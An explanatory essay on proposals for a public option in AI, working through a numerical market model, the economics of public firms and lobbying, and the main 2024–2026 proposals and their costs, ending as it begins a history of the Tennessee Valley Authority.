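# A public option for AI: the proposals, the precedents and the resistance of incumbents

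## What a public option is and why sellers fight it

A public option is a good or service that a government provides alongside private sellers, at a set price or free, and that nobody has to use. Americans often use public options without calling them that. Vanderbilt University's *Project on Public Options and Governance* lists public schools beside private schools, public golf courses beside private ones, and the Postal Service beside FedEx and UPS. The term became famous when Congress argued over whether the health reform of 2010 should include a government insurance plan that people could buy in place of a private one. The final law did not include one. Since about 2023, some lawyers and legislators have wanted a public option for artificial intelligence, in the form of publicly owned computing power or publicly built AI models.

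The usual definition of a public option comes from *The Public Option* (2019), by the law professors Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt and Anne Alstott of Yale. *The Public Options Tool Kit* (Kahn, 2026), a paper for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, quotes their definition. A government programme counts if it offers people something important without overcharging them, and if it "coexists, quite peaceably," with private sellers of the same thing. "Quite peaceably" is optimistic, because private sellers have often fought public ones hard, and much of the reason is financial.

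Sitaraman and Alstott distinguish two forms of public option, "baseline" and "competitive", according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. A baseline option guarantees everyone a minimum. Public libraries, for example, let anyone borrow books while bookshops carry on selling them, and nobody expects libraries to bring down the price of novels. *Challenges in Designing Equitable Public Options* also classes Social Security, the American state pension, as a baseline option. A competitive option sells to the same customers as private firms do. A public health insurer would be one, and *The Original and Still the Best* describes that insurer as competing on a level playing field. Supporters of a competitive option want it to change what private firms charge people who never sign up for it, so it can serve its own customers well and still fail to achieve that aim. In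 AI, free computing time for university researchers would be a baseline option, and a public chatbot priced against the commercial ones would be a competitive one.

Other policies address the same problems. Regulation and subsidies leave supply in private hands. Regulation restricts what sellers may do, while a subsidy, such as a voucher or tax credit, helps buyers pay. Nationalisation transfers private firms to the state, and if the state takes all of them, buyers can no longer choose a private one. A public option adds a public seller and leaves private firms free to set their own prices.

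Sitaraman and Alstott don't think a public option is always the right tool. In an interview with Robert Kuttner, co-editor of *The American Prospect*, they said that a single regulated provider often makes more sense for water or power lines, where a second network would be wasteful, and that policing and subsidies may be enough where a market already works and the good is not essential. They were also unenthusiastic about Kuttner's idea of a public rival to Facebook, partly because a government platform that limited speech would raise First Amendment questions. A government chatbot would presumably raise them too.

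### The AI vocabulary

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Training* sets the weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its predictions, then usually trains it further on specific tasks and on human judgments of its answers. *Inference* is running the trained model to answer a request. Training and inference both need *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them.

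Training is mostly a fixed cost. A developer pays for it before the model has any customers, and the amount is the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a hundred million. Inference is mostly a unit cost, since each answer adds a small expense.

A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Running a large one takes a lot of compute, so it costs money even when the weights are free.

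The AI industry has four layers. Nvidia and a handful of others design the chips at the bottom. Cloud companies fill data centres with those chips and rent them out; Vanderbilt University puts cloud computing at $600 billion and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant firms. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on computing power they rent or own. The top layer is the applications people use, such as coding assistants and tutoring programs. Some companies, most visibly Google, operate in several layers. A public option could enter at any layer, and the layer determines who loses. A public cloud, for example, would take business from Amazon but give Nvidia another customer.

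### A worked example

Suppose demand for a service follows P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity on sale and P is the price at which buyers take all of it. Two private firms supply it at a unit cost of 20, and each chooses its quantity taking the other's as given (Cournot competition). The first firm's profit is (80 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, which is highest at q₁ = (80 − q₂)/2. The second firm's problem is identical, so each sells 26.67 units. Total output is 53.33 and the price is 46.67. Each firm makes a profit of 711, for a total of 1,422. Consumer surplus, the gap between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay, is 53.33²/2, which is also 1,422.

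Now a public seller enters the market. Its unit cost is 30, 50% higher than the private firms', but it offers to sell any amount to anyone at 30.

No buyer will now pay a private firm more than 30, so a firm that holds back output can no longer push the price up. It only loses sales to the public seller, giving up a margin of 10 on each. The private firms therefore expand until they supply all 70 units that buyers want at that price (they can undercut the public seller by a penny to break a tie), and the public seller may end up with no customers. The private firms' joint profit falls to 700 and consumer surplus rises to 2,450.

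The sum of profit and consumer surplus rises from 2,844 to 3,150, a gain of about 306, because buyers value the 16.67 extra units at more than the 20 each costs to make. The scheme is worthwhile only if the public seller's fixed cost is no more than that gain. A public data centre that cost 400 to keep standing by would still leave buyers much better off, but the country as a whole would lose 94. An auditor who judged the scheme by its customer numbers would call it a failure whether its fixed cost was above or below 306.

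The same numbers show how the neighbouring policies differ, if each aims to get buyers a price of 30.

| Policy | Buyers pay | Consumer surplus | Firms' joint profit | Cost to the public purse | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.67 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 0 | 2,844 |
| Subsidy to buyers of 25 a unit | 30 | 2,450 | 2,450 | 1,750 | 3,150 |
| Legal price cap at 30 | 30 | 2,450 | 700 | enforcement | 3,150, less enforcement |
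| Public standing offer at 30 | 30 | 2,450 | 700 | fixed cost | 3,150, less fixed cost |
| Nationalisation, at the state's unit cost of 30 | 30 | 2,450 | 0 | purchase of the firms | 2,450 |

Under the subsidy, buyers pay 30 but sellers collect 55, and taxpayers cover the difference. The firms' profit rises by more than 1,000, which explains a lot of the politics. Kahn makes a similar complaint about vouchers in higher education, where existing colleges raised their prices and dubious new ones opened to collect the money. On paper, the price cap does exactly as well as the public seller, provided the regulator knows that 30 covers the firms' costs. Firms have every reason to claim that it doesn't. A public seller learns the cost of production by producing, which is why it is called a yardstick.

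### When the public product is worse

So far the public product has been as good as the private one. If it is instead worth g less to every buyer, for example because it is slower or less capable, buyers will stay with a private firm at any price up to 30 + g. At g = 10 this ceiling puts the price at 40, and the total gain falls from 306 to 156. At g = 16.67 the ceiling reaches 46.67, the price the two firms charged without a public seller, and beyond that point the public seller has no effect.

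The sum of the public seller's unit cost and its quality gap has to stay under 46.67. If its cost matched the private firms' cost of 20, its quality gap could be anything up to 26.67. For a public AI model, the gap is how much worse users find it than the best commercial models, and it surely differs between a teacher drafting letters and a bank's software team.

Inattentive buyers weaken a public option's effect on prices, much as a quality gap does. *The Irony of Health Care's Public Option* cites a growing body of research showing that people choose badly among health insurance plans, and concludes that a public plan cannot push prices down unless many buyers switch to it. In the worked example, prices can fall without anyone switching, but only if the private firms believe that buyers would otherwise switch.

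Chile has tested a public option that was much cheaper than private sellers but less convenient and with less choice. The country's three biggest pharmacy chains were caught in a collusion scandal in 2008, and in October 2015 a left-wing mayor opened the first municipal pharmacy. By the end of 2018, 146 of the country's 344 counties had one. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2022) used the staggered opening dates to separate the effect of the pharmacies from other trends. The municipal pharmacies charged about a third of the private price for the same drugs. However, the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home, and the municipal ones had longer waits and stocked about 2 products for each drug, compared with 15 at private pharmacies.

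Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies in the area had lost about 4 percent of their sales, but their prices had risen by 1 percent.

In the worked example that cannot happen, because every buyer has the same g. In Chile buyers differed. Those who cared most about price left, and the private pharmacies charged their remaining customers a little more. A public pharmacy in every county would still cut the nation's yearly drug spending by 1.5 percent, or $58 million, which is 4 percent more than the programme would cost (the published version by Atal and colleagues gives 1.6 percent). Ignoring the private price rise would have overstated the saving by 64 percent. So a public option with a big quality gap can help the people who use it and leave everyone else no better off, or slightly worse off.

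The example also assumes that the public seller has unlimited capacity from the first day and that every later government will keep selling at cost. It ignores how thinner profits affect the private firms' investment in better products. It also leaves out the private firms' fixed costs, which is a serious omission for AI. Suppose each firm must spend 500 before it sells anything. In the original duopoly, each makes 211 after that cost. With the public seller present, each earns 350 before the fixed cost and loses 150 after it, so one of them quits. The survivor sells all 70 units at 30 and makes 200. Buyers still pay 30. But if a later government shuts the public seller down, the survivor becomes a monopolist and charges 60 until a rival comes back, well above the 46.67 that buyers paid at the start.

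### When the public firm really produces

A *mixed oligopoly* is a market in which a public firm competes with private firms that have market power. Economists have studied such markets since the 1960s. In most of that work, the public firm chooses how much to produce, aiming to maximise total surplus instead of profit, and makes no standing offer to buyers. *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, a 2024 survey by Poyago-Theotoky, works through a case with one private firm and a less efficient public one, in which the price again falls to the public firm's unit cost.

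With the numbers from above, that framework gives the same price, 30, and the same consumer surplus, 2,450, as the standing offer. But the public firm keeps adding output until the price equals its own cost, while each private firm stops at 10 units because selling more would lower the price. The public firm, the least efficient producer in the market, therefore makes 50 of the 70 units and wastes 10 on each. Total surplus is 2,650, which is 500 less than with the standing offer and 194 less than with no public firm.

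The best-known result in the field comes from *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989), which compares a public firm that maximises welfare with the same firm run for profit. Every firm has the same cost, f + (k/2)q², so each additional unit costs more than the last. The welfare maximiser expands until price equals the cost of its last unit, which lowers the price for everybody. But its last units then cost more than the extra units private firms could have made instead. The lower price outweighs this inefficiency when there are few private firms. As their number grows, competition lowers the price anyway, and eventually welfare is higher if the public firm maximises profit too.

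The switch can come with as few as three private rivals. This example again uses demand of P = 100 − Q, with k = 1, and leaves out fixed costs because they are the same either way. With one private rival, total surplus is 3,200 if the public firm maximises welfare and 3,125 if it maximises profit. With two rivals the figures are 3,611 and 3,600. With three they are 3,878 and 3,889, so profit maximisation gives the higher surplus. With three rivals, the welfare-maximising public firm's last unit costs 28.6, while each private firm's costs only 14.3. Poyago-Theotoky reports that the case for privatising the public firm disappears if it can commit to its output before the others choose theirs. The theory therefore favours public production in concentrated markets, which several layers of AI are, but the gains in these examples are small, at most 75 on 3,125.

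The mere threat of a public seller can also have some effect. Delbono and Lambertini (2014), in *Nationalization as credible threat against tacit collusion*, modelled a government that announces it will take over one firm if the industry colludes. The threat is credible because carrying it out would raise total surplus, and it deters collusion because firms prefer ordinary competition to sharing the market with a welfare-maximising public firm. The government therefore never has to act on it. The gain to buyers is modest, since, translated loosely into the numbers above, the price falls from the cartel's 60 to 46.67, not to 30. The model also makes the strong assumption that the government knows the industry's costs and demand exactly.

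### Two losers, ten million winners

In the worked example, the two firms together lose 722 from the standing offer and buyers gain 1,028. If those figures are in millions of dollars a year and there are ten million buyers, each firm would lose $361 million a year and each buyer would gain about $103.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the smaller total is likely to win. He argued that, contrary to the general assumption, a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is perfectly rational. Each member enjoys the result whether or not he contributed, and in a large group his own contribution changes nothing. Large groups therefore act only if someone can compel the members or offer them something separate for joining. A small group may need neither. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives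 the example of an industry with two large firms, where each gets half the benefit of any lobbying, so one of them may gain by lobbying alone.

In the example, suppose that $20 million of lobbying lowers the chance of the public option passing by ten percentage points. That is worth $36 million to each firm, so either would pay the full $20 million alone. A buyer who gives $20 to the campaign for the public option raises its chance of passing by about one in ten million, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to her, so she is better off keeping the money. Olson noted that no major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and includes most of them.

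George Stigler, a Chicago economist, applied the argument to government in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He treated the state's power to compel as something industries get from political parties in return for votes and money. "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry". He listed what an industry wants from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, control over substitutes and complements, and help in fixing prices. A public option is both a new rival and a substitute, so on this account incumbents should want the state to prevent it even more than they want the state's money. Cash also attracts new firms that take a share of it, a drawback not shown in the table's subsidy line. Stigler used this to explain why oil refiners preferred import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year, to a direct payment of half that size.

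His best evidence is the weight limits that states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, limits were looser where railways had long hauls and faced less competition from trucks.

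The rest of Stigler's evidence is weaker than his fame suggests. He also tried to predict when each state began to license various occupations, but acknowledged that over half of his coefficients were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the phrase "as a rule" as its main example. Sam Peltzman, one of Stigler's Chicago colleagues, later offered a softer version of the argument. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that rules that do some good can still favour large firms, because a big bank can absorb the paperwork that drives out a small one.

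Concentrated interests sometimes lose, as they did when Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, explains that by Olson's logic the public should be badly underrepresented when lawmakers take up pollution, because a few companies pay for clean air and millions of people each benefit slightly. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits are concentrated or diffuse, as The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) recalls. A policy with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, such as a competitive public option, calls for what he named entrepreneurial politics, in which somebody makes a career out of mobilising people who would otherwise not take part.

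Chile had such a person in the first mayor to open a pharmacy. His popularity soared, and within months dozens of mayors from every party had copied him. The mayors could point to a scandal, and each could act without asking a national legislature. An AI public option would rarely have either advantage. It might, however, have some organised buyers on its side, because universities, hospitals and large companies also buy AI, and a customer that spends $50 million a year on it has a reason to hire a lobbyist.

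When Kuttner raised the danger of capture, Sitaraman and Alstott replied that public options resist it rather well because they are simple and visible, and because people who use programmes like Social Security or Medicare will defend them. This seems right about programmes that already have millions of users, but a proposed programme has no users to defend it. Incumbents so have the strongest reason to fight before the programme opens or while it is small, and starting small may not placate them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Reimagining the Public Option*, the legal scholar Allison Hoffman expects that even a plan that begins by filling gaps and grows slowly would draw opposition from the insurers it threatens.

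### When the opposition is right

None of this makes the incumbents wrong, because a firm that stands to lose $361 million will make the best argument it has, whether or not that argument is good.

The complaint about unfair subsidy is sometimes correct. Suppose the public seller in the example, whose true cost is still 30, charges 15 and taxpayers cover the difference. Both private firms close because they can't match that price at a cost of 20. Buyers take 85 units and gain a surplus of 3,612, but taxpayers pay 1,275. That leaves a total surplus of about 2,340, roughly 500 less than before anyone intervened. A public seller can discipline private firms while covering its unit cost, but if it sells below that cost, it can drive out more efficient producers. Subsidies can be hard to spot in practice because they may come as cheap credit, free land or a tax exemption. In Chile, the loudest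 fairness complaint concerned the independent pharmacies, which had about 20 percent of the market. They had no part in the chains' collusion and lacked the buying power to match the public price.

A critic at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a public option would crowd out new firms by making it harder for them to win customers, and that new firms produce most disruptive innovations. The fixed-cost version of the example partly supports this, since a price held near unit cost leaves little to pay for the next product. In AI, the margin on inference pays for much of the next round of training. Atal and colleagues tested for one related effect, a change in the range of products that private pharmacies stocked, and found none. That is mildly reassuring about shops but is little evidence about research. The same critic also points out, as advocates tend not to,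 that a public seller faces the same underlying costs as everyone else. Child care is expensive mainly because it takes a lot of people's time, and government ownership doesn't change that. A public AI lab would pay as much for chips and electricity as any other customer of its size.

Poyago-Theotoky reports no consensus on how well public firms are run, citing one large review in which most studies found state-owned firms less efficient and another that leans towards public ownership. One line of theory predicts that public firms will be better run, because a government that cares about consumers as well as profit gains more from each improvement. The Chilean pharmacies bought their drugs well, through a state agency that pooled their orders with those of public hospitals, but ran their shops rather badly. Mayors had more reason to open a pharmacy before the local elections of October 2016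 than to keep it open late. Openings clustered in the months before the vote, and when the researchers told shoppers about a municipal pharmacy, support for the mayor rose by about 6 percentage points, though that estimate is only marginally significant.

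## The proposals for a public AI option

The proposals for a public option in AI are much less concrete than a municipal pharmacy, whose premises, staff and prices a critic can check. Supporters agree that government should own something, but they differ on which layer of the industry that should be, whether ordinary people or only researchers would use it, and how good it would have to be. Several of the proposals don't include a cost estimate.

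### A public cloud, and rules for the private ones

The academic case for a public option starts from market concentration. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that several layers of the AI industry are highly concentrated, partly because of the technology itself. Training is a fixed cost, so the biggest developer can spread it most thinly. Concentration is easiest to measure in the cloud layer, where Amazon has 29 percent of revenue, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025). *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) warned that such concentration can chill investment, harm users further down the chain and threaten national security.

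In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) propose that government run its own cloud, datasets and model development, and regulate private AI roughly as it regulates utilities. One rule, structural separation, would stop a firm from owning two neighbouring layers of the AI supply chain. A railway that owns a coal mine can refuse to carry a rival mine's coal, or charge so much that the rival closes. A cloud company that develops its own models could likewise refuse to serve other developers or overcharge them. Another rule, nondiscrimination, would make a cloud company serve every customer on the same terms.

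Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on both government supercomputers and commercial AI infrastructure, quoted much of that paper to attack it in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He rejected the railway comparison, arguing that coal and railways are each useful to many industries, whereas a data centre is worthless without chips and the chips are worthless without a model to run. That seems to me to strengthen the comparison. A mine beside a single railway line has no other way to reach buyers, and a developer that depends on one company's data centres is in much the same position.

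Government employees would run the public side of Sitaraman and Pascal's scheme for government agencies, researchers and non-profit groups that test models for safety. Sitaraman and Pascal promised that it would complement private AI without crowding it out. But it would not sell to ordinary customers, so it would not limit the prices they pay. It could affect only what the government pays. In the worked example, an agency that can build a tool for 30 has no reason to pay a contractor 46.67, and Sitaraman and Pascal expected contractors to bid lower once they knew this.

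### A model that private firms have to match

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, want a public seller that serves ordinary customers. Nathan Sanders is not Senator Bernie Sanders, who has his own plan. Federal or state governments would develop and operate AI models through public institutions, and private firms would have to meet or beat them to win business. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, call this a "competitive baseline" and compare it to a public health insurer. Their proposal is a competitive option in Sitaraman and Alstott's sense, despite the word "baseline".

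They envision competition mostly on things other than price. Their example is Apertus, a model that Swiss universities trained on public supercomputers. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks, but they praise its openness, its use of renewable power and its respect for copyright. Those qualities put pressure on private firms only if customers care enough about them to accept a weaker model. A hospital that has to account for its data might, but a software company probably wouldn't.

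Sanders and Schneier also distinguish public AI from *sovereign AI*, which is AI capacity located in a particular country or controlled by it. A government that subsidises a privately owned data centre on its own soil gets sovereign AI, but may have no say over whom the data centre serves or what it charges. A publicly owned model that runs on a foreign company's cloud is public but not sovereign. Sanders and Schneier think big technology companies often use the term "sovereign AI" to sell to governments.

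By August 2026 Schneier and Sanders had gone further. Their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argued that the two companies may never make a lasting profit. Frontier models lose their value within months, the best ones perform much alike, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the companies if investors give up on them. Bodies like the national laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres at strictly regulated prices. The plan would nationalise only these two firms, so buyers could still go to Google.

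This weakens the case for a public model as a competitive baseline. If rivals already hold prices below what OpenAI and Anthropic need, a public seller isn't needed to lower them. A public model might still be worth having for its openness, but a baseline does the most good where sellers have power over price. Cloud companies have more of that power than model developers, who have little by Schneier and Sanders's own account.

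### Public goods at every layer

The best answer to that difficulty is an older warning from the Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and technologists. Its white paper argued that AI firms sell cheaply at first and that people should distrust the low prices. Social media, browsers and app stores won their users on good terms, then raised prices or cut quality once leaving became difficult. I am not sure that AI models lock people in to the same degree. If the best models are nearly interchangeable, a customer can switch in an afternoon, although one that has built its software around a single supplier's tools will take longer.

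Under the Network's definition of public AI, people must have access free or at cost, the public must have ultimate control over development, and the result must have steady enough funding to maintain it and protection from later privatization. A regulator, a public agency, a data trust or a citizens' assembly could hold that control, so "public" covers more than government departments.

The white paper calls for shared goods at each layer, including code, datasets and compute, and for public utilities that combine several layers. It also calls for inventions that the market neglects, such as a medical AI built on data that hospitals hesitate to share. The roadmap in its summary includes no budget figures. The Network writes of public options "setting a dependable price and quality floor", which is mistaken about price, because a public seller sets a ceiling on price and a floor under quality.

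In May 2026, *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein brought the idea to a much larger readership. "Perhaps there should be at least one frontier-level model under direct public control," he wrote in a column that another paper reprinted as *There's something else we should be worrying about*. He did not say who would operate the model or what it would cost. Within a week, the Washington Examiner published a reply, *The government has no business in AI* (2026).

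The rest of Klein's list is more modest. The government would buy compute and make it affordable to universities and public agencies, because a public university can't pay for the enormous quantities that Goldman Sachs can. It would promise to buy a drug or other solution if somebody finds one, as it did with covid vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. It would also clean up its own datasets and pay for new ones. Klein's best evidence is the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that the National Science Foundation began funding in the 1970s. Without it, Google DeepMind could not have built AlphaFold, the structure-predicting program whose designers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. The example strongly supports public data but not a public model, because a private company built AlphaFold.

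| Proposal | Compute | Data | Model | Inference service | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitaraman and Pascal | Public cloud, with utility-style rules for private ones | Public datasets | Public development, including frontier models for safety tests | Mainly for government and researchers | Government staff |
| Sanders and Schneier | Existing public supercomputers, as in Switzerland | Properly licensed | Public models that private ones must match | Open to ordinary customers | Federal or state institutions |
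| Public AI Network | Shared clusters for small firms and community groups | Public datasets, including local languages | Public models, alone or inside a utility | Free or at cost to everyone | Agencies, utilities, trusts or other accountable bodies |
| Klein | Affordable compute for universities and agencies | Cleaned government data and new scientific datasets | Perhaps one at frontier level | Help with taxes and government services | Not named |

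isolarii's *Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026), a newer scheme from a small publisher, is built around a reformed public university. All of these plans overlap on compute and data, where the public money would go on things that private firms could also use. The expensive disagreement is over the model. Klein, like Sitaraman and Pascal, wants government at the frontier, while Sanders and Schneier are pleased with a model that is well short of it.

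### Shares instead of a seller

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would give the public half of existing AI companies through a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would hold and vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Broadband Breakfast reported that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts, and that a firm with other lines of business would give up stock only in the AI part.

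The senator's office says a 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would own the other half. Otherwise the fund would have to sell shares and lose votes. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) support public shareholding but expect it to bring in only tens of billions of dollars a year at current valuations, and they care more about the votes than the income.

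President Trump likes the general idea. His administration took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and in June 2026 he described a possible "partnership with the American public" in AI (Cappelletti and Kim, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, 2026). The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one (Fortune, 2026). In July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company.

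OpenAI has proposed its own version, a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI describes its ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "early and exploratory", and left open where the money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has elsewhere suggested a yearly levy of 2.5 percent of a large company's market value, payable in shares. If companies paid with newly issued shares and the fund never sold any, it would own half of each company after about 28 years. Altman told Senator Sanders that he could not support taking half now.

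None of these plans adds a seller to the market. Suppose a public fund owns half of each of the two firms in the worked example. While the firms compete, the price stays at 46.67 and the fund's share of the profit is 711. If the fund used its votes to make them act as one firm, the price would rise to 60, its share would rise to 800, and buyers would lose 622 of surplus. A fund accountable for its returns would therefore have an incentive to reduce competition.

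Sanders and Schneier object to public shares for roughly this reason. They argue that a government that owns AI stock has a motive to remove regulation, suppress competition and encourage AI even where it is a bad idea. If Nvidia's value doubles from $5 trillion, the fund's stake in it doubles too, and the fund's managers will support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to the plan because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in stock.

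The best reply to critics of state ownership comes from the People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank. These critics complain both that the state will chase profit and neglect regulation and that it will ignore profit and regulate too much. Which of these happens, if either, depends on the officials in charge. Ownership lets the government act faster and more precisely than it can through regulation. Trump stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, from outsourcing some computing jobs, and he used the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open. A regulator might have needed years of rulemaking to do either.

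These cases are small, and the steel one supports a different conclusion. A golden share gives a government a veto over certain decisions but almost no claim on profits, so the government can have control without the conflict of interest. A government can also exert blunt control without owning any shares. The People's Policy Project itself notes that Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model while the government owned none of Anthropic.

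Both camps cite Norway. Sanders and Schneier say that its wealth fund has large stakes in oil companies and hasn't made them greener, and that dependence on those companies has held back the government's own climate policy. Wilkins and Tucker answer that the fund votes its shares to limit executive pay, and that the government has told it to push all of its 7,000-odd companies towards net-zero emissions by 2050. The People's Policy Project points out that Norway keeps its 67 percent of the oil company Equinor in a portfolio of strategic holdings, separate from the diversified fund. Making a company less profitable costs an owner much more when it holds two thirds of the shares than when the company is one of 7,000 in which it has small stakes.

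Owning half of a few AI companies would be much more like Norway's stake in Equinor. The conflict-of-interest argument is therefore stronger against Senator Sanders's bill than against OpenAI's diversified fund. That fund would also have very little say over how OpenAI behaves, which may be part of its appeal to OpenAI.

Sanders and Schneier would instead raise the money through taxes, either on the energy that data centres use or on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI firms meter usage. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. A token tax raises more when people use more AI, including in the careless ways that worry Sanders and Schneier, and the corporate income tax already gives the federal government an interest in every profitable company. But a government that only taxes AI firms has no seat on their boards and doesn't lose money as soon as a rival appears.

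### Cost, speed and staff

In a 2024 critique, Lockwood argued that a public lab could not feasibly compete head-on with the largest AI companies. He thought it would cost too much even by government standards, move too slowly, and fail to hire the people it needed. He describes the critique as angry margin notes and says he is not an expert in AI or policy, but his objections are still the right ones to test because he had seen how government computing works.

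He put no figure on the cost. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in June 2026 of companies building $100 billion data centres. Ball used the round number rhetorically, so it indicates the scale of private ambitions, not the price of training one model. If government bought one such centre and wrote it off over five years, it would cost $20 billion a year before electricity and wages. That would take up a tenth of the research portfolio Congress manages, which Schneier and Sanders put at about $200 billion.

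In the worked example, the public standing offer gave buyers a gain of 306 on private sales of 2,489, or about 12 percent. If AI were as uncompetitive as that duopoly and the public product were just as good, buyers would need to spend about $160 billion a year on AI for their gain to cover the $20 billion cost. They would need to spend more in a more competitive market. A lab that only trained models and left others to serve them to the public would need far fewer chips.

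The physical scale is also hard to match. One data centre under construction in Michigan, which Altman visited in June 2026, will cover 1.65 million square feet, or about 29 American football fields. Lockwood doubted that any of the government's top supercomputers could train a trillion-parameter model to completion. Apertus has since been fully trained on a public machine, but it is well behind the leading models.

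Speed has become a bigger problem since he wrote. Ball argues that developers have to earn back the cost of training in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Federal money can take longer to arrive. Wilkins and Tucker recall that officials needed two years to commit the grants of the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, a climate programme that Congress created in 2022. A public lab on that schedule would miss several generations of models. It would also need more than one grant, because its model would need replacing almost as soon as people had begun to rely on it.

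Lockwood also asked what happens to the chips when Congress fails to pass a budget. A site that costs $20 billion a year wastes about $55 million each day it sits idle, so the 43-day shutdown of autumn 2025 would have wasted about $2.4 billion.

He ridiculed Sitaraman and Pascal's hope of "more affordable mission-driven staff", and said that to compete for AI experts the government would have to pay them more than the president. The president earns $400,000 a year. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, 250 times as much. Even if Altman exaggerated tenfold, the bonuses would far exceed any civil-service salary. Schneier and Sanders are less troubled by this than most. They want a nationalised OpenAI or Anthropic to pay its staff civil-service salaries, and say that anybody dissatisfied can go elsewhere. Many of the best people would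 leave unless the private labs had collapsed too.

The United States usually gets around these limits by having a contractor run the laboratory. Lockwood cites UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy. A contractor can pay more than the civil service, and when Congress failed to pass a budget during Lockwood's time in government computing, his employer paid his salary until funding resumed. But this arrangement would leave much of the expertise outside government, and Sitaraman and Pascal wanted public AI partly to bring that expertise in.

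Government could skip training, download an open-weight model and pay only for the compute to run it. This route is much cheaper, and it is more attractive now than when Lockwood wrote. Sitaraman returned to the subject in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* after DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, had matched or beaten American models with a fraction of the resources. DeepSeek's success makes a public model more affordable and makes the model layer look less like a natural monopoly.

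A cheap public service that runs a model several months old has little effect on what private firms charge, because competition has already cut the margins on models of that quality. To restrain the price of the newest models, it would have to offer something nearly as good within the same few months, which costs billions. A service a few months behind could still be useful as a baseline option for a school or county office that can't pay for a commercial subscription, but lower private prices would no longer be a reason to build it.

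## Public electricity: the Tennessee Valley Authority as a price yardstick

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the best-known American case of a public seller that set out to bring private prices down. The federally owned corporation began with dams on the Tennessee River in the 1930s and now supplies nearly all of Tennessee's electricity. The private power companies campaigned against it and sued it, and the largest one in Tennessee eventually sold its business to the TVA.

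The Tennessee Valley Authority has its origins in a large dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the Army began building in 1918 to supply electricity to plants that would make nitrates for explosives. The war ended soon afterwards. In the 1920s private firms offered to buy the site, while supporters of public power wanted the government to keep it and sell the electricity. President Coolidge blocked one bill for public operation, and President Hoover vetoed another in 1931 (Schmalensee 2016, *Socialism for Red States in the Electric Utility Industry*). Hoover thought that government should regulate power companies, and that competing with them would "break down the initiative and enterprise of the American people".

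### Roosevelt's yardstick

In his *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*, Roosevelt (1932) said that private capital should develop most utilities, and he did not want to nationalise the industry. But he didn't trust inspection alone to produce fair prices, because most utilities are monopolies and the companies had often chosen the members of the state commissions that regulated them.

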